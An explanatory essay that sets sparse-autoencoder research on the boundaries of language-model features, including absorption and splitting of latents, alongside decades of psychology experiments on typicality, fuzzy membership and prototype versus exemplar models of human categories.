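# Should learned model features be expected to have crisp category boundaries?

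## Concepts, features and dictionary latents

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a small network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few units out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each unit will match something a person could name, like French text or the colour red. Many units do seem to match, at least on the inputs that activate them most strongly. But a closer look often shows that a unit skips some members of a category it otherwise covers well, or that a category with one unit in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Researchers disagree about whether the tool causes these problems or the networks' own concepts are less tidy than people expected. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about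 human concepts since the 1970s.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, in which one unit is active on tokens (words or pieces of words) that start with S, but not on "short". The model can still spell "short", and a simple classifier can read the initial S from the model's internal activations for that word. So either the dictionary failed to capture information that the model has, or the unit never stood for "starts with S".

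### Activation vectors and feature directions

At each layer of the model, and for each token, the numbers form an *activation vector*: a list of d numbers, with d often in the thousands, which one can also picture as an arrow in a space of d dimensions. The *linear representation hypothesis* is a claim about what these arrows consist of. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum, which in slightly simpler notation is:

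h(x) ≈ v₁(x)·w₁ + v₂(x)·w₂ + … + vₙ(x)·wₙ

Here h is the activation vector for the input x. Each w is a fixed direction representing one property, and each v is how strongly x has that property. For any one input, nearly all the v's should be zero. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. Its vector should contain directions for tennis, each player, events in England, decisive victories and perhaps a few other properties, but none for algebraic geometry.

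The strong version of the hypothesis holds that every concept has a direction of this kind, and the weak version holds that only some do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find good support for the weak version, since linear classifiers can predict many properties from activations, and adding a single direction to a model's activations can change its behaviour in a targeted way. They also list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version.

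A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly tracks far more properties than the few thousand this would allow. It can still do so if the directions overlap somewhat and few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three features in a plane and 120° between each pair of directions. If only one feature is present, at strength t, measuring the vector along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves the correct values, t, 0 and 0. But if all three features are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, the same vector as when no feature is present, so no method of reading the vector could distinguish the two cases.

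Researchers call this packing *superposition*. It works when features are rare enough that such collisions seldom happen. Under favourable conditions, the number of dimensions a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once, and only logarithmically with the total number of features. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because the main observation behind it, that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, can have other causes.

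### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large unknown stock, one can try to learn the stock from the activations alone. Neuroscientists did something similar with natural images in the 1990s and, as Barez and colleagues recount, found a surprising likeness between the learned pieces and the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. The version that interpretability researchers use most is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. It has two steps:

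z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

The *encoder*, E, turns the activation vector h into a much longer list z, which has one number for each *latent*. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either silent or active at some positive strength. The *decoder*, D, then rebuilds the vector. Each latent has its own direction in D, and the rebuilt vector ĥ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant c. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary's *width*. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

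‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one, so it penalizes inaccuracy. The second is the sum of all the latents' strengths multiplied by a chosen number λ, so it penalizes activity. For example, it equals 3λ when three latents are active at strength 1, and λ when only one is. Neither term measures whether a latent matches a category, so training favors a latent that is active on every member of a category only if that improves accuracy or reduces total activity.

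Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the latents' strength instead. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction would halve this penalty without changing the rebuilt vector, so SAE builders usually fix each direction's length at one. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each input. For all these designs, researchers report the average number of active latents per input as *L0*. A low L0 means a very sparse dictionary.

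In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained an influential early SAE on a one-layer language model. They used it to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units, which they called features. The word has caused confusion ever since, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects called features, including individual neurons and the nodes of circuits. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must both predict that a concept is present and affect what the model does.

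A *category* is a set of things that someone treats as the same kind, such as birds or words that start with S. A *concept* is whatever a mind or a model uses to sort things into the category, and it need not have a name in any human language. A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents and uses. A *latent* is one learned unit of a dictionary. It may match a whole feature, part of one, or a blend of two, and training doesn't guarantee which.

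### Checking a latent against a category

To test a latent, researchers take labelled inputs and check whether it is active on those in the category and inactive on the rest. *Precision* is the share of activating inputs that belong to the category. *Recall* is the share of the category's members that activate the latent. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), is a common summary of precision (P) and recall (R); the "starts with S" latent has an F1 of 0.81. Much early work judged latents by reading the examples that activated them most, which gives some evidence about precision and almost none about recall. A latent can pass that test and still have a *hole*, meaning a clear member of the category that doesn't activate it.

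Labels define what the category contains, but they don't show whether the model represents it. To test that, researchers use a *probe*, a linear classifier trained with labels to read a property from the activations. The probe multiplies each of the d numbers by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Chanin and colleagues trained probes for all 26 first letters and compared each with the latent that best matched it, across the residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. No SAE did as well as the probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in dictionaries with a high L0. So whether a latent looks too narrow or too broad depends partly on a setting chosen by the person who trained the dictionary.

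The comparison favors the probe a little, since it was trained with labels and the SAE was not. A probe may also find something that the trained model never uses, because, as Shi and colleagues note, linear classifiers can read a broad range of properties even from networks with random weights. It may also miss features that are there. If a model stores two rare features in opposite directions along a single line, a decoder that handles positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear probe explains only half the variance of each. Stronger studies therefore also switch a latent off and check how the model's output changes.

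Categories are often nested. A general feature is the *parent* of a specific one, its *child*, if the child never occurs without it. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word 'short'". In *absorption*, the parent's latent doesn't activate on some members of its category because a child's latent carries the parent's direction there. In *splitting*, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary cover a category that one latent covered in a smaller dictionary. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) distinguishes the two by direction. In its simple model of splitting, the new latents all keep the parent's direction, while in its model of absorption, inputs with both features get a new direction that combines the general feature with the specific one.

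### What "crisp" can mean

People who ask whether features have crisp boundaries may have any of three properties in mind.

One sense of "crisp" is having just two states, fully on and fully off. SAE latents lack this property by construction, since an active latent can take any positive strength. This affects how failures are counted, because a latent can be too weak without being off. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) notes that discussions of absorption usually concern its "hard" form, which considers only whether a latent is active. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses cases where the parent's latent is active but weaker than it should be, so they think it probably underestimates absorption.

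A feature can also be crisp in the sense of having a definite boundary between members and non-members, even if its strength varies a great deal among members. Every ReLU latent trivially has such a boundary, because its activation on a given input is either zero or positive. The boundary may still be in the wrong place, as it is when a latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short".

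Another property is coverage, which means that one unit is active on the whole category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formalizes this by collecting, for each category, the units that are active on every training example in it. If there are none, no single unit covers the category, though several units together may still hold all the relevant information. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for lowercase "l" at the start of a word and another for uppercase "L". Neither covers the L words alone, but together they may mark them out quite sharply. Chanin and colleagues regard this kind of split as fairly harmless, since a researcher can easily find both halves.

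The answer also depends on whether the boundary in question belongs to the category in the world, the model's representation of it, or the dictionary's latent. Words that start with S form an exact category regardless of what any model does, because spelling determines which words belong, but no comparable rule determines which restaurant reviews are harsh. One dataset in *A Geometric View* contains sentences from Yelp reviews labeled from one to five stars. The labels are exact, but a reviewer who gave three stars might have given four on another day. A model could represent an exact category loosely, for instance if it were bad at spelling, or impose a sharp boundary on a vague one. The dictionary's latents also have their own boundaries.

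The word "short" clearly starts with S, and the model handles it correctly, so the gap is only in the latent. First letters are therefore an excellent test case, but probably an unrepresentative one. When a category is vague, nobody can be sure whether a missed item is a gap in the latent or a doubtful member of the category.

Even a clear mismatch between a latent and a label does not necessarily mean the latent is wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may merge two properties that usually occur together. A dictionary with one latent for the pair would then describe the model correctly, even though it would not match a list of the true properties. Whether that latent is wrong depends on whether the dictionary was meant to recover the world's categories or the model's features.

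### Two rival answers

On one view, the failures are artifacts of the training objective, which distorts the model's definite features, and better dictionaries will fix them. The cleanest evidence comes from Chanin and colleagues, who built artificial data from features that were exactly on or off, so they knew the right answer in advance. The SAE recovered the features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, the latent for the second failed to fire on inputs that contained both. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this arrangement. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) likewise derives splitting and absorption from the optimal solution for a sparse dictionary. It treats absorption as splitting with a leftover class, in which the general latent comes to mean "none of the other subcategories".

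Peng and colleagues make the most ambitious case for definite features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed set, and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. They then prove that any dictionary with fewer directions must use at least 2K of them at once on some inputs to describe the same activations exactly. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which requires a second word to cancel the sidewalk. The theory also predicts that parent features that disappear as a dictionary grows should return when it grows further, if the sparsity setting is right.

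The test covered two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and used dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the latents at width 4K had matches in all five larger dictionaries. On three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest widths. These results are evidence against the idea that dictionaries divide activations arbitrarily, though the roughly 30% of latents without matches in all five still need explaining. They are less direct evidence about whether features have crisp boundaries, since a direction can be stable across dictionaries while its feature shades off gradually.

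On the other view, the failures reflect how the model organizes its concepts. A latent is one direction with a cutoff, and a concept may not have that shape. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that splitting is unavoidable when a feature occupies several dimensions and the dictionary must reconstruct it accurately with fewer active latents than dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the usual picture of concepts as directions with a picture of concepts as points, in which a set of landmarks traces out a curved shape and each activation is a blend of a few landmarks. The landmark picture is closer to psychological theories on which people categorize things by comparing them with typical or remembered cases. If it is roughly right, having many latents for one category may not be a defect, and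 it was a mistake to expect a single latent with a clean boundary.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) partly reconciles the two views. It argues that each SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space, so it finds the concepts that fit that assumption and may miss those that don't. A failure caused by the method can therefore still be informative, because which designs fail on which concepts is evidence about the model.

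Nobody seriously disputes that a sparsity penalty can produce holes when the true features are known. The disagreement is about trained models, whose true features are unknown. Shi and colleagues stress that results from artificial data apply to these models only to the extent that the artificial features resemble the model's own. Researchers can change the dictionary's objective without changing the model and see whether the hole closes, or they can test how the model handles the items the dictionary missed. The model spells "short" as reliably as neighbouring words, which favours the artifact view for that word. If a model were also slower or less accurate on the items its dictionary missed, the case for the other view would be much stronger.

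## What experiments found about how people sort things

Psychologists study human concepts through behaviour because they have no activation vectors to read. They ask people whether one thing is a kind of another, time the answers, and sometimes ask again a few weeks later. The speed and consistency of the answers vary a great deal between members of ordinary categories. This variation was hard to explain with the theory that most researchers held until the 1970s.

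### The classical theory and Wittgenstein's games

According to the classical theory, a concept is a definition. It lists attributes that every member of the category must have (each is *necessary*) and that together guarantee membership (they are jointly *sufficient*). The usual example is that a bachelor is an unmarried adult man. Koriat and Sorka (2017) explain that under this theory, a thing that lacks even one of the attributes is not a member, so the boundary is rigid and no case is ambiguous. The theory also doesn't allow degrees of membership, since all members meet the same conditions. Psychologists often call these attributes "features", which can be confused with the features of a language model.

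Smith and Medin (1981) found the theory's assumptions in psycholinguistics and in laboratory studies of how people learn concepts. They admitted that some of the researchers they cited had not cared much about defending it. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin, who wrote a landmark 1956 book in the field, were more interested in the strategies people use to work out which attributes matter. Many of the laboratory studies used artificial categories with rules that the experimenters had written, so they can show that people are able to learn a rule but not that a word like "furniture" has one.

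Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that nobody can find an attribute that all games share. Many games have winners and losers, but there are none when a child throws a ball against a wall and catches it. Chess takes skill, while ring-a-ring-a-roses takes almost none. Board games resemble card games in some ways and card games resemble ball games in others, much as members of a family may share a nose or a way of walking without having any one trait that they all share. For example, four members might have the attributes AB, BC, CD and DE, so that each overlaps with a neighbour but no attribute belongs to all four.

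This is a challenge more than a proof, because someone may still find a cleverer definition of "game". Psychologists could more easily test whether ordinary people rely on any such definition when they sort things.

### Better and worse examples

In a 1973 study, Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, took six members from each of eight categories and asked people to rate how well each one fitted their idea or image of the category. The ratings were reliable, and people were faster to confirm sentences such as "A robin is a bird" when the member was rated a better example of its category.

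Rosch had picked those six members to differ widely, so a larger study was needed. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) reports ratings from 209 students for 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, birds, vehicles and furniture. The instructions described a retriever as a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese as a less doggy one, then asked for ratings from 1 (a very good example) to 7. The average ratings from two random halves of the students correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. Students from the east and west coasts of the United States agreed almost as well. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1.

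These ratings measure *typicality*, meaning how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. They are a poor guide to category boundaries because students were instructed to use 7 both for members that fit the category very badly and for things that are not members at all. A 7 for "telephone" therefore doesn't show whether a student considered it a bad example of furniture or not furniture at all.

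Rosch also tested whether typicality affects what a category's name brings to mind. Participants saw two pictures or two words and decided whether both belonged to the same category. On some trials, they received the category's name two seconds beforehand. When the two items were identical, the name helped more with good examples than with poor ones. She had found a stronger effect with colours, where the name sped up decisions about good reds and slowed decisions about poor ones. A separate experiment checked that the effect of category names was not due to people refusing to count the poor examples as members. So the word "furniture" seems to prepare people for some pieces of furniture better than others, even when they accept all of them as furniture.

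Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for what makes one member a better example than another. They chose 20 members from each of six categories, and 400 students had a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes. Two judges removed obvious errors and filled in obvious gaps. Rosch and Mervis then counted how many of the category's 20 members had each attribute, and scored each member by adding up the counts for its own attributes:

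family resemblance = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

Here k is the number of attributes the member has, and each n is the number of members that share one of those attributes. If 12 of the 20 vehicles had wheels, "has wheels" would add 12 to the score of each of those 12, while an attribute unique to one vehicle would add only 1.

The scores predicted the earlier typicality ratings very well. The table gives the rank correlation for each category and the number of attributes that its five most typical members all shared, and that its five least typical members all shared.

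| Category | Correlation with typicality | Shared by five most typical | Shared by five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Hardly any attribute applied to every member of a category. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. Even the shared attributes mostly couldn't define a category, because they also applied to things outside it. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread.

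Participants often insisted that all members of a category must share some attributes, even when they couldn't name one that had no counterexamples. Rosch and Mervis thought this illusion arose because people who hear a category's name think of its best examples, which do have a lot in common. A researcher who judges a dictionary latent by its strongest activations could similarly overestimate how much all the inputs that activate it share.

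Correlations in natural categories can't show that shared attributes cause typicality, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how many letters each string shared with the others. People learned the strings with more overlap more easily, identified them faster afterwards and rated them as better examples. This is good evidence that overlap produces typicality, but not that categories lack definitions. Rosch and Mervis didn't claim otherwise, since they expected family resemblance to matter whether or not a category also had formal criteria for membership.

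### Doubtful members

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students yes-or-no questions about whether an item belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students judged 540 such pairs, then judged them all again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, and gave the same answers in both sessions. But they disagreed with one another about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and nonmembers.

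We learn much more about boundaries from this than from the typicality ratings, because the students had to choose yes or no. Sharp boundaries that differ from person to person could explain why people disagreed with each other, but not why they also contradicted themselves.

Even so, the result does not show *graded membership*, the idea that things can belong to a category to a degree. A student who changes her mind about bookends may regard them as partly furniture. She may instead have a sharp cutoff that changes from week to week, or think there is a correct answer and be guessing at it. Yes-or-no answers would look much the same in all three cases.

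### When a car seat is a chair but not furniture

If all chairs are furniture, then anything that is a chair must be furniture. Logicians call this pattern *transitivity*, and it holds whenever one category lies entirely inside another. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, looked for cases where people's judgments violate it. In one of his examples, people may call a car seat a kind of chair, and call chairs furniture, but deny that a car seat is furniture.

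In Hampton's first experiment, 20 students judged whether 80 objects counted as beds, chairs, lamps, shelves or cases, and then whether each object was furniture. Among the cases where the student accepted the general statement (that chairs are furniture, say), 22% broke transitivity. In the second experiment, with 22 students and eight general categories, the figure was 21%, ranging from 2% to 44% depending on the categories. Hampton picked the objects to produce this pattern, so these figures don't show how common it is in everyday life. They do show that it is easy to produce, and it isn't random, because different groups of students mostly broke transitivity on the same objects. When the students in the second experiment rated the general statements again at the end, they were no less confident in them, even though they had just judged the counterexamples.

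Ambiguous words could account for at most about half of the objects. A car headlamp and a table lamp are lamps in different senses, for example, and perhaps only the table lamp is furniture. Hampton tested this explanation with the 44 objects that divided opinion most evenly. If ambiguity were the full explanation, students who stayed consistent should have used the strict sense of the word and rejected the object from both categories. There were 230 such responses, but also 232 that accepted the object in both.

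Hampton's explanation is that people take "a chair is a kind of furniture" to mean that chairs are *typically* furniture. He thought most of them would say no if asked whether all chairs are furniture. A car seat may resemble chairs in some ways, such as having a back and being for sitting on, while chairs resemble other furniture in different ways, such as standing in rooms. Each resemblance is strong enough for people to accept that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but a car seat has too little in common with furniture in general to count as furniture.

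Dictionary research, by contrast, treats every example of a child feature as an example of its parent. This is right for words that start with S, but it may be wrong for furniture if the model learned the category from people who don't treat it as fully nested. A furniture latent that doesn't activate on car seats could then accurately reflect how people use the word, and it would be a mistake to call the missing activation a hole.

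### Better and worse even numbers

By the early 1980s, many psychologists took graded ratings and response times as signs that a category has no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, checked this inference by running the same tests on categories that do have definitions. They were already suspicious of prototype theories, which say that people compare things with a summary of the typical member, because such theories have trouble explaining the meanings of combined phrases. They tested four everyday categories from earlier research (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that they supposed to be well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure).

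The first experiment repeated Rosch's 1973 rating task. People gave graded ratings for all eight categories. For example, they rated 4 as a better even number than 106. The second experiment repeated her timing task. People were faster to confirm that an item belonged to a category when it was a good example, in both the well-defined and the everyday categories.

These results could mean that participants really thought some even numbers were more even than others. In the third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues therefore asked new participants whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, and then gave them the rating task. The participants judged categories like odd number to be all-or-none, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

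So typicality doesn't by itself show graded membership. Whether a number is even depends only on whether two divides it, and the people who rated 4 a better example than 106 knew that. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, conclude more generally that prototype structure is no evidence either way about whether people represent a category as graded. Likewise, a latent that is stronger on some members of a category than on others doesn't by itself show that membership is graded.

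The experiment shows that ratings look the same whether or not a category has a definition, so it doesn't show that fruit has a hidden one. It also doesn't undermine McCloskey and Glucksberg's results, which came from inconsistent decisions about membership rather than from ratings.

### Cores and identification procedures

Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory to explain their results. A concept has a *core*, which determines what belongs to the category, and an *identification procedure*, a quick and fallible way of recognizing members. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of a parent, while the identification procedure might rely on grey hair and a rocking chair. On this theory, typicality ratings and fast decisions reflect the identification procedure, while considered judgements about membership use the core. Armstrong and colleagues were not fully satisfied with this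 theory, and in the second part of their discussion they argue that lists of attributes are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership must reflect different psychological processes. A robin and a penguin are both birds without qualification, so each has a degree of membership of 1, but the robin is more typical. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, replied that this doesn't follow, because one quantity can produce both results. In his *threshold model*, s is how similar a thing is to what the person has stored about the category, T is its typicality and M is its degree of membership:

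T = t(s)

M = m(s)

As similarity rises, the typicality function t keeps rising, while the membership function m starts near 0, climbs through a borderline region and levels off near 1. Robins and penguins both lie on the flat upper part of m, so they are equally birds, but they still differ in typicality, T. Hampton compares this to a teacher who uses the same marks to decide who passes and to rank the best students.

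In this model, the sharpness of the boundary depends on how steeply m rises. Two categories could have identical typicality ratings even if one has a narrow borderline region and the other a wide one. The model also does not specify what people compare things with, which is the point on which formal theories of categorization differ.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, used McCloskey and Glucksberg's published data on 482 items from 17 categories to test whether one similarity scale underlies judgements of both typicality and category membership. If it does, the share of people who say an item belongs to a category should rise steadily with the item's typicality. The data mostly fit this pattern. After a correction for differences between the categories' rating scales, typicality predicted about 86% of the variation in the share of yes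 answers. Obvious members and nonmembers can raise this figure, so Hampton also looked at the 324 items that drew between 5% and 95% yes answers. The predicted and observed shares still correlated at 0.85.

The fit was much better for some categories than others, and 36 items departed clearly from the curve. People called whales, porpoises and seals fish less often than their typicality ratings would suggest, and called tomatoes and olives fruit more often. Some of the other exceptions have ordinary explanations, such as unfamiliar animals getting low typicality ratings. But the dual theory would predict the results for whales and tomatoes, since appearance seems to affect typicality more and an item's underlying nature seems to affect membership more. Hampton accepts this as some support for the theory, but points out that people might instead use a single kind of similarity in both tasks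 and weight the attributes differently in each.

Lance Rips (1989) tried to separate judgements of similarity from judgements of category membership. He asked people to imagine a round object midway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Across a set of such questions, people put the object in the more variable category, like pizza, in 63% of answers, but judged it more similar to the fixed one, like the coin, in 69%. So a thing can be more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. Hampton replies that quarters may require a closer match than pizzas do, which a similarity theory can handle by giving the two categories different thresholds. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman (1994) found that the split appeared only when people thought aloud while deciding.

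In a second experiment, Rips told people about a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals turned into something like an insect. People judged the result more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of the creature's life cycle, they judged the early form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Different thresholds can't explain these results, because the stories differ only in the cause of the change. Hampton had complaints about the design, including low agreement among participants, but accepted that unusual cases like these may break the normal link between similarity and category membership.

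Other evidence suggests that many people's cores, if they have them, are weak. In a 1995 study, Hampton described an animal that had two zebra parents but looked and behaved just like a horse because of an experimental diet. Only a third of participants said it was really a zebra, and only a third said that fruit from an orange tree was really an orange when special growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon. If the core of "zebra" is having zebra parents, most participants gave more weight to the animal's appearance and behavior. But some may have believed that a diet could change an animal's species, in which case they were reasoning from a mistaken theory of biology and not from similarity.

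Hampton exempts prime numbers, triangles and kinship terms from his account because they have explicit definitions. But Gary Lupyan (2013) found that people make errors even with categories like these. Some educated adults classified 798 as odd, and many did not count scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, as triangles. They made such errors without time pressure, and even when they could state the rule correctly. A defender of the dual theory can say that they failed to consult the core, but if people who know the rule still misjudge clear members, it is less obvious how much the core controls their ordinary sorting. Humans can evidently have something like a hole in an exact category without a sparse dictionary causing it.

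### How typicality shifts with context

Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1987 that typicality is much less stable than Rosch's figures suggest. The averages for whole groups of people are very reliable, with correlations above 0.90, but when he compared pairs of individuals, their ratings correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.6. These findings are compatible, because averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each person. If any two people's ratings correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about:

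nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the ratings of any two students correlate at r = 0.3 on average, the average ratings of two groups of n = 100 students will correlate at about 0.98. So Rosch's correlations of 0.97 or more between halves of her sample don't imply that any particular student shared the average ordering.

The same person's ratings also change with the perspective they take. Barsalou's American participants rated robins and eagles as typical birds from their own point of view, but favoured swans and peacocks when he asked them to adopt a Chinese perspective. Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben showed in 1983 that the surrounding sentence can also change what seems typical. In a sentence about milking an animal on a farm, cows and goats become better examples of "animal" than horses are.

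The best examples of some categories are extreme rather than average. The best example of a food to eat on a diet has hardly any calories, even if dieters rarely eat foods like that. Barsalou called such standards *ideals* and found in 1985 that they affect even ordinary categories. For instance, a weapon's effectiveness partly determines how typical people consider it.

Barsalou concluded that each time people use a word, they assemble a temporary concept from a larger body of knowledge rather than retrieve a fixed one, and that what they include depends on the situation. A more cautious reading is that the stored concept stays the same and the situation changes which attributes count. It is hard to tell from ratings alone which reading is right. Either way, a single list of typicality scores describes a category in one context, usually that of a student rating isolated words on a form.

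### The level people name first

People usually call a kitchen chair a "chair", rather than the more specific "kitchen chair" or the more general "furniture". Rosch, Mervis and three colleagues argued in 1976 that this middle level is special and called it the *basic level*. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, parts, and categories*, describe the reasoning that attributes come in bundles and basic categories follow those bundles. For example, things with beaks also tend to have wings, fly and build nests. People can list few attributes that all vehicles share and many that all cars share, but they can add very few for two-door cars.

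Several kinds of evidence pointed to the same "basic" level of categories. In Rosch and Mervis's summary of the experiments, these are the most general categories whose members people handle with the same movements. They are also the most general whose members are similar enough in shape for people to recognize an average outline. Young children sort things at this level first, and adults normally use its names.

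Rosch and her colleagues tried to identify the basic level using *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. A category's total cue validity is the sum over its attributes. They expected this total to be highest at the basic level, because chairs have more attributes in common than pieces of furniture do, and kitchen chairs share most of their attributes with other chairs. Gregory Murphy pointed out in 1982 that this is impossible when categories are nested. Every bird is an animal, so having wings predicts "animal" at least as well as it predicts "bird". Total cue validity therefore never falls as categories become more general, and it can't peak at a middle level. Later measures avoid this problem by also counting how many of a category's members have each attribute. Murphy's objection didn't undermine the evidence for the basic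 level, which came from people's behaviour rather than the formula.

The basic level depends partly on the person. Participants in studies by Rosch and her colleagues treated "bird" and "tree" as basic, although the researchers had expected "robin" and "maple" to be. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor found in 1991 that bird and dog experts recognized specific kinds in their own field as quickly as they recognized birds or dogs in general.

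The level at which people name something also depends on how typical it is of its category. In *Pictures and Names* (1984), Pierre Jolicoeur, Mark Gluck and Stephen Kosslyn asked people to name pictures and found that they tended to call a robin a bird but a penguin a penguin. The researchers proposed that a picture first makes contact with memory at an *entry level*, which is the basic level for typical members and a more specific level for atypical ones. People then use what they know, such as the fact that penguins are birds, to reach a more general category, but they need to take in more detail from the picture to reach a more specific one.

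People's tendency to say "penguin" before "bird" looks only a little like absorption. They still agree that a penguin is a bird, and they say "penguin" first because penguins are unusual birds, whereas "short" is not an unusual example of a word starting with S. If typicality contributed to a dictionary's failures, a general bird latent should miss penguins and ostriches more often than robins, even when all three are equally common in the text.

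## Prototype, exemplar and mixed models of categories

Hampton's threshold model could use similarity to a *prototype*, a summary of the category's central tendency, or to *exemplars*, the individual members a person remembers. Psychologists have turned both ideas into algorithms, and the two kinds can categorize the same item differently even when they measure similarity in the same way.

### A category with a stray member

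Suppose some objects differ only in length. A person has learned that category A has members at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and that category B has members at 5 and 6. She then meets a new object of length 8. Both algorithms need a rule that turns distance into similarity, and a common choice is:

s(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|)

An object has a similarity of 1 to itself, about 0.37 to something one unit away and about 0.14 to something two units away.

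The *prototype model* averages the members of each category and compares the new object x with the two averages, p and q:

P(A) = s(x, p) / [s(x, p) + s(x, q)]

The average of A is 3.75 and the average of B is 5.5. The new object is 4.25 units from A's average and 2.5 from B's, so its similarities to them are about 0.014 and 0.082. The probability of A is therefore about 0.15.

The *exemplar model* skips the averaging. It adds up the object's similarity to every remembered member of A to get a total a, does the same for B to get b, and compares the totals:

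P(A) = a / (a + b)

The member at 9 contributes 0.368 to A's total, and the other three together contribute 0.010. B's two members contribute 0.050 and 0.135. The probability of A is 0.378 / (0.378 + 0.185), or about 0.67.

The models disagree because averaging discards the fact that A has a member at 9. The prototype model gives even that member only a 0.15 chance of being an A, while the exemplar model gives it a 0.94 chance. The example was designed to produce this disagreement. Without the member at 9, both models would give the new object less than a 0.06 chance of being an A.

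The boundaries differ too. If the person always picks the more probable category, the prototype model puts everything below 4.625 in A and everything above it in B. The exemplar model puts everything below about 4.05 or above about 7.63 in A, and everything in between in B.

### The context model

In the early 1970s, the evidence seemed to favour prototypes. People who had practised sorting a set of patterns could classify each category's central pattern, which they had never seen, almost as well as the patterns they had practised. After several days, they had forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the central ones.

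Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that memory for individual examples could produce both results. A central pattern resembles many stored examples of its own category and few of any other, so its total similarity to the category is high without anyone computing an average. Medin and Schaffer modelled forgetting as stored examples becoming harder to tell apart. This hurts practised patterns more than the central one, because much of their advantage comes from exactly matching their own stored records.

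Medin and Schaffer's *context model* gives each attribute a similarity value, which is 1 if two things match on it and between 0 and 1 if they differ. The overall similarity is the product of these values. If yellow and blue have a similarity of c, and circles and triangles have a similarity of f, then a yellow circle and a blue triangle have a similarity of c·f. Because the values are multiplied, one large difference can make the overall similarity low however many attributes match. Medin and Schaffer's example is a mannequin, which looks human in many ways but which nobody takes for a human being.

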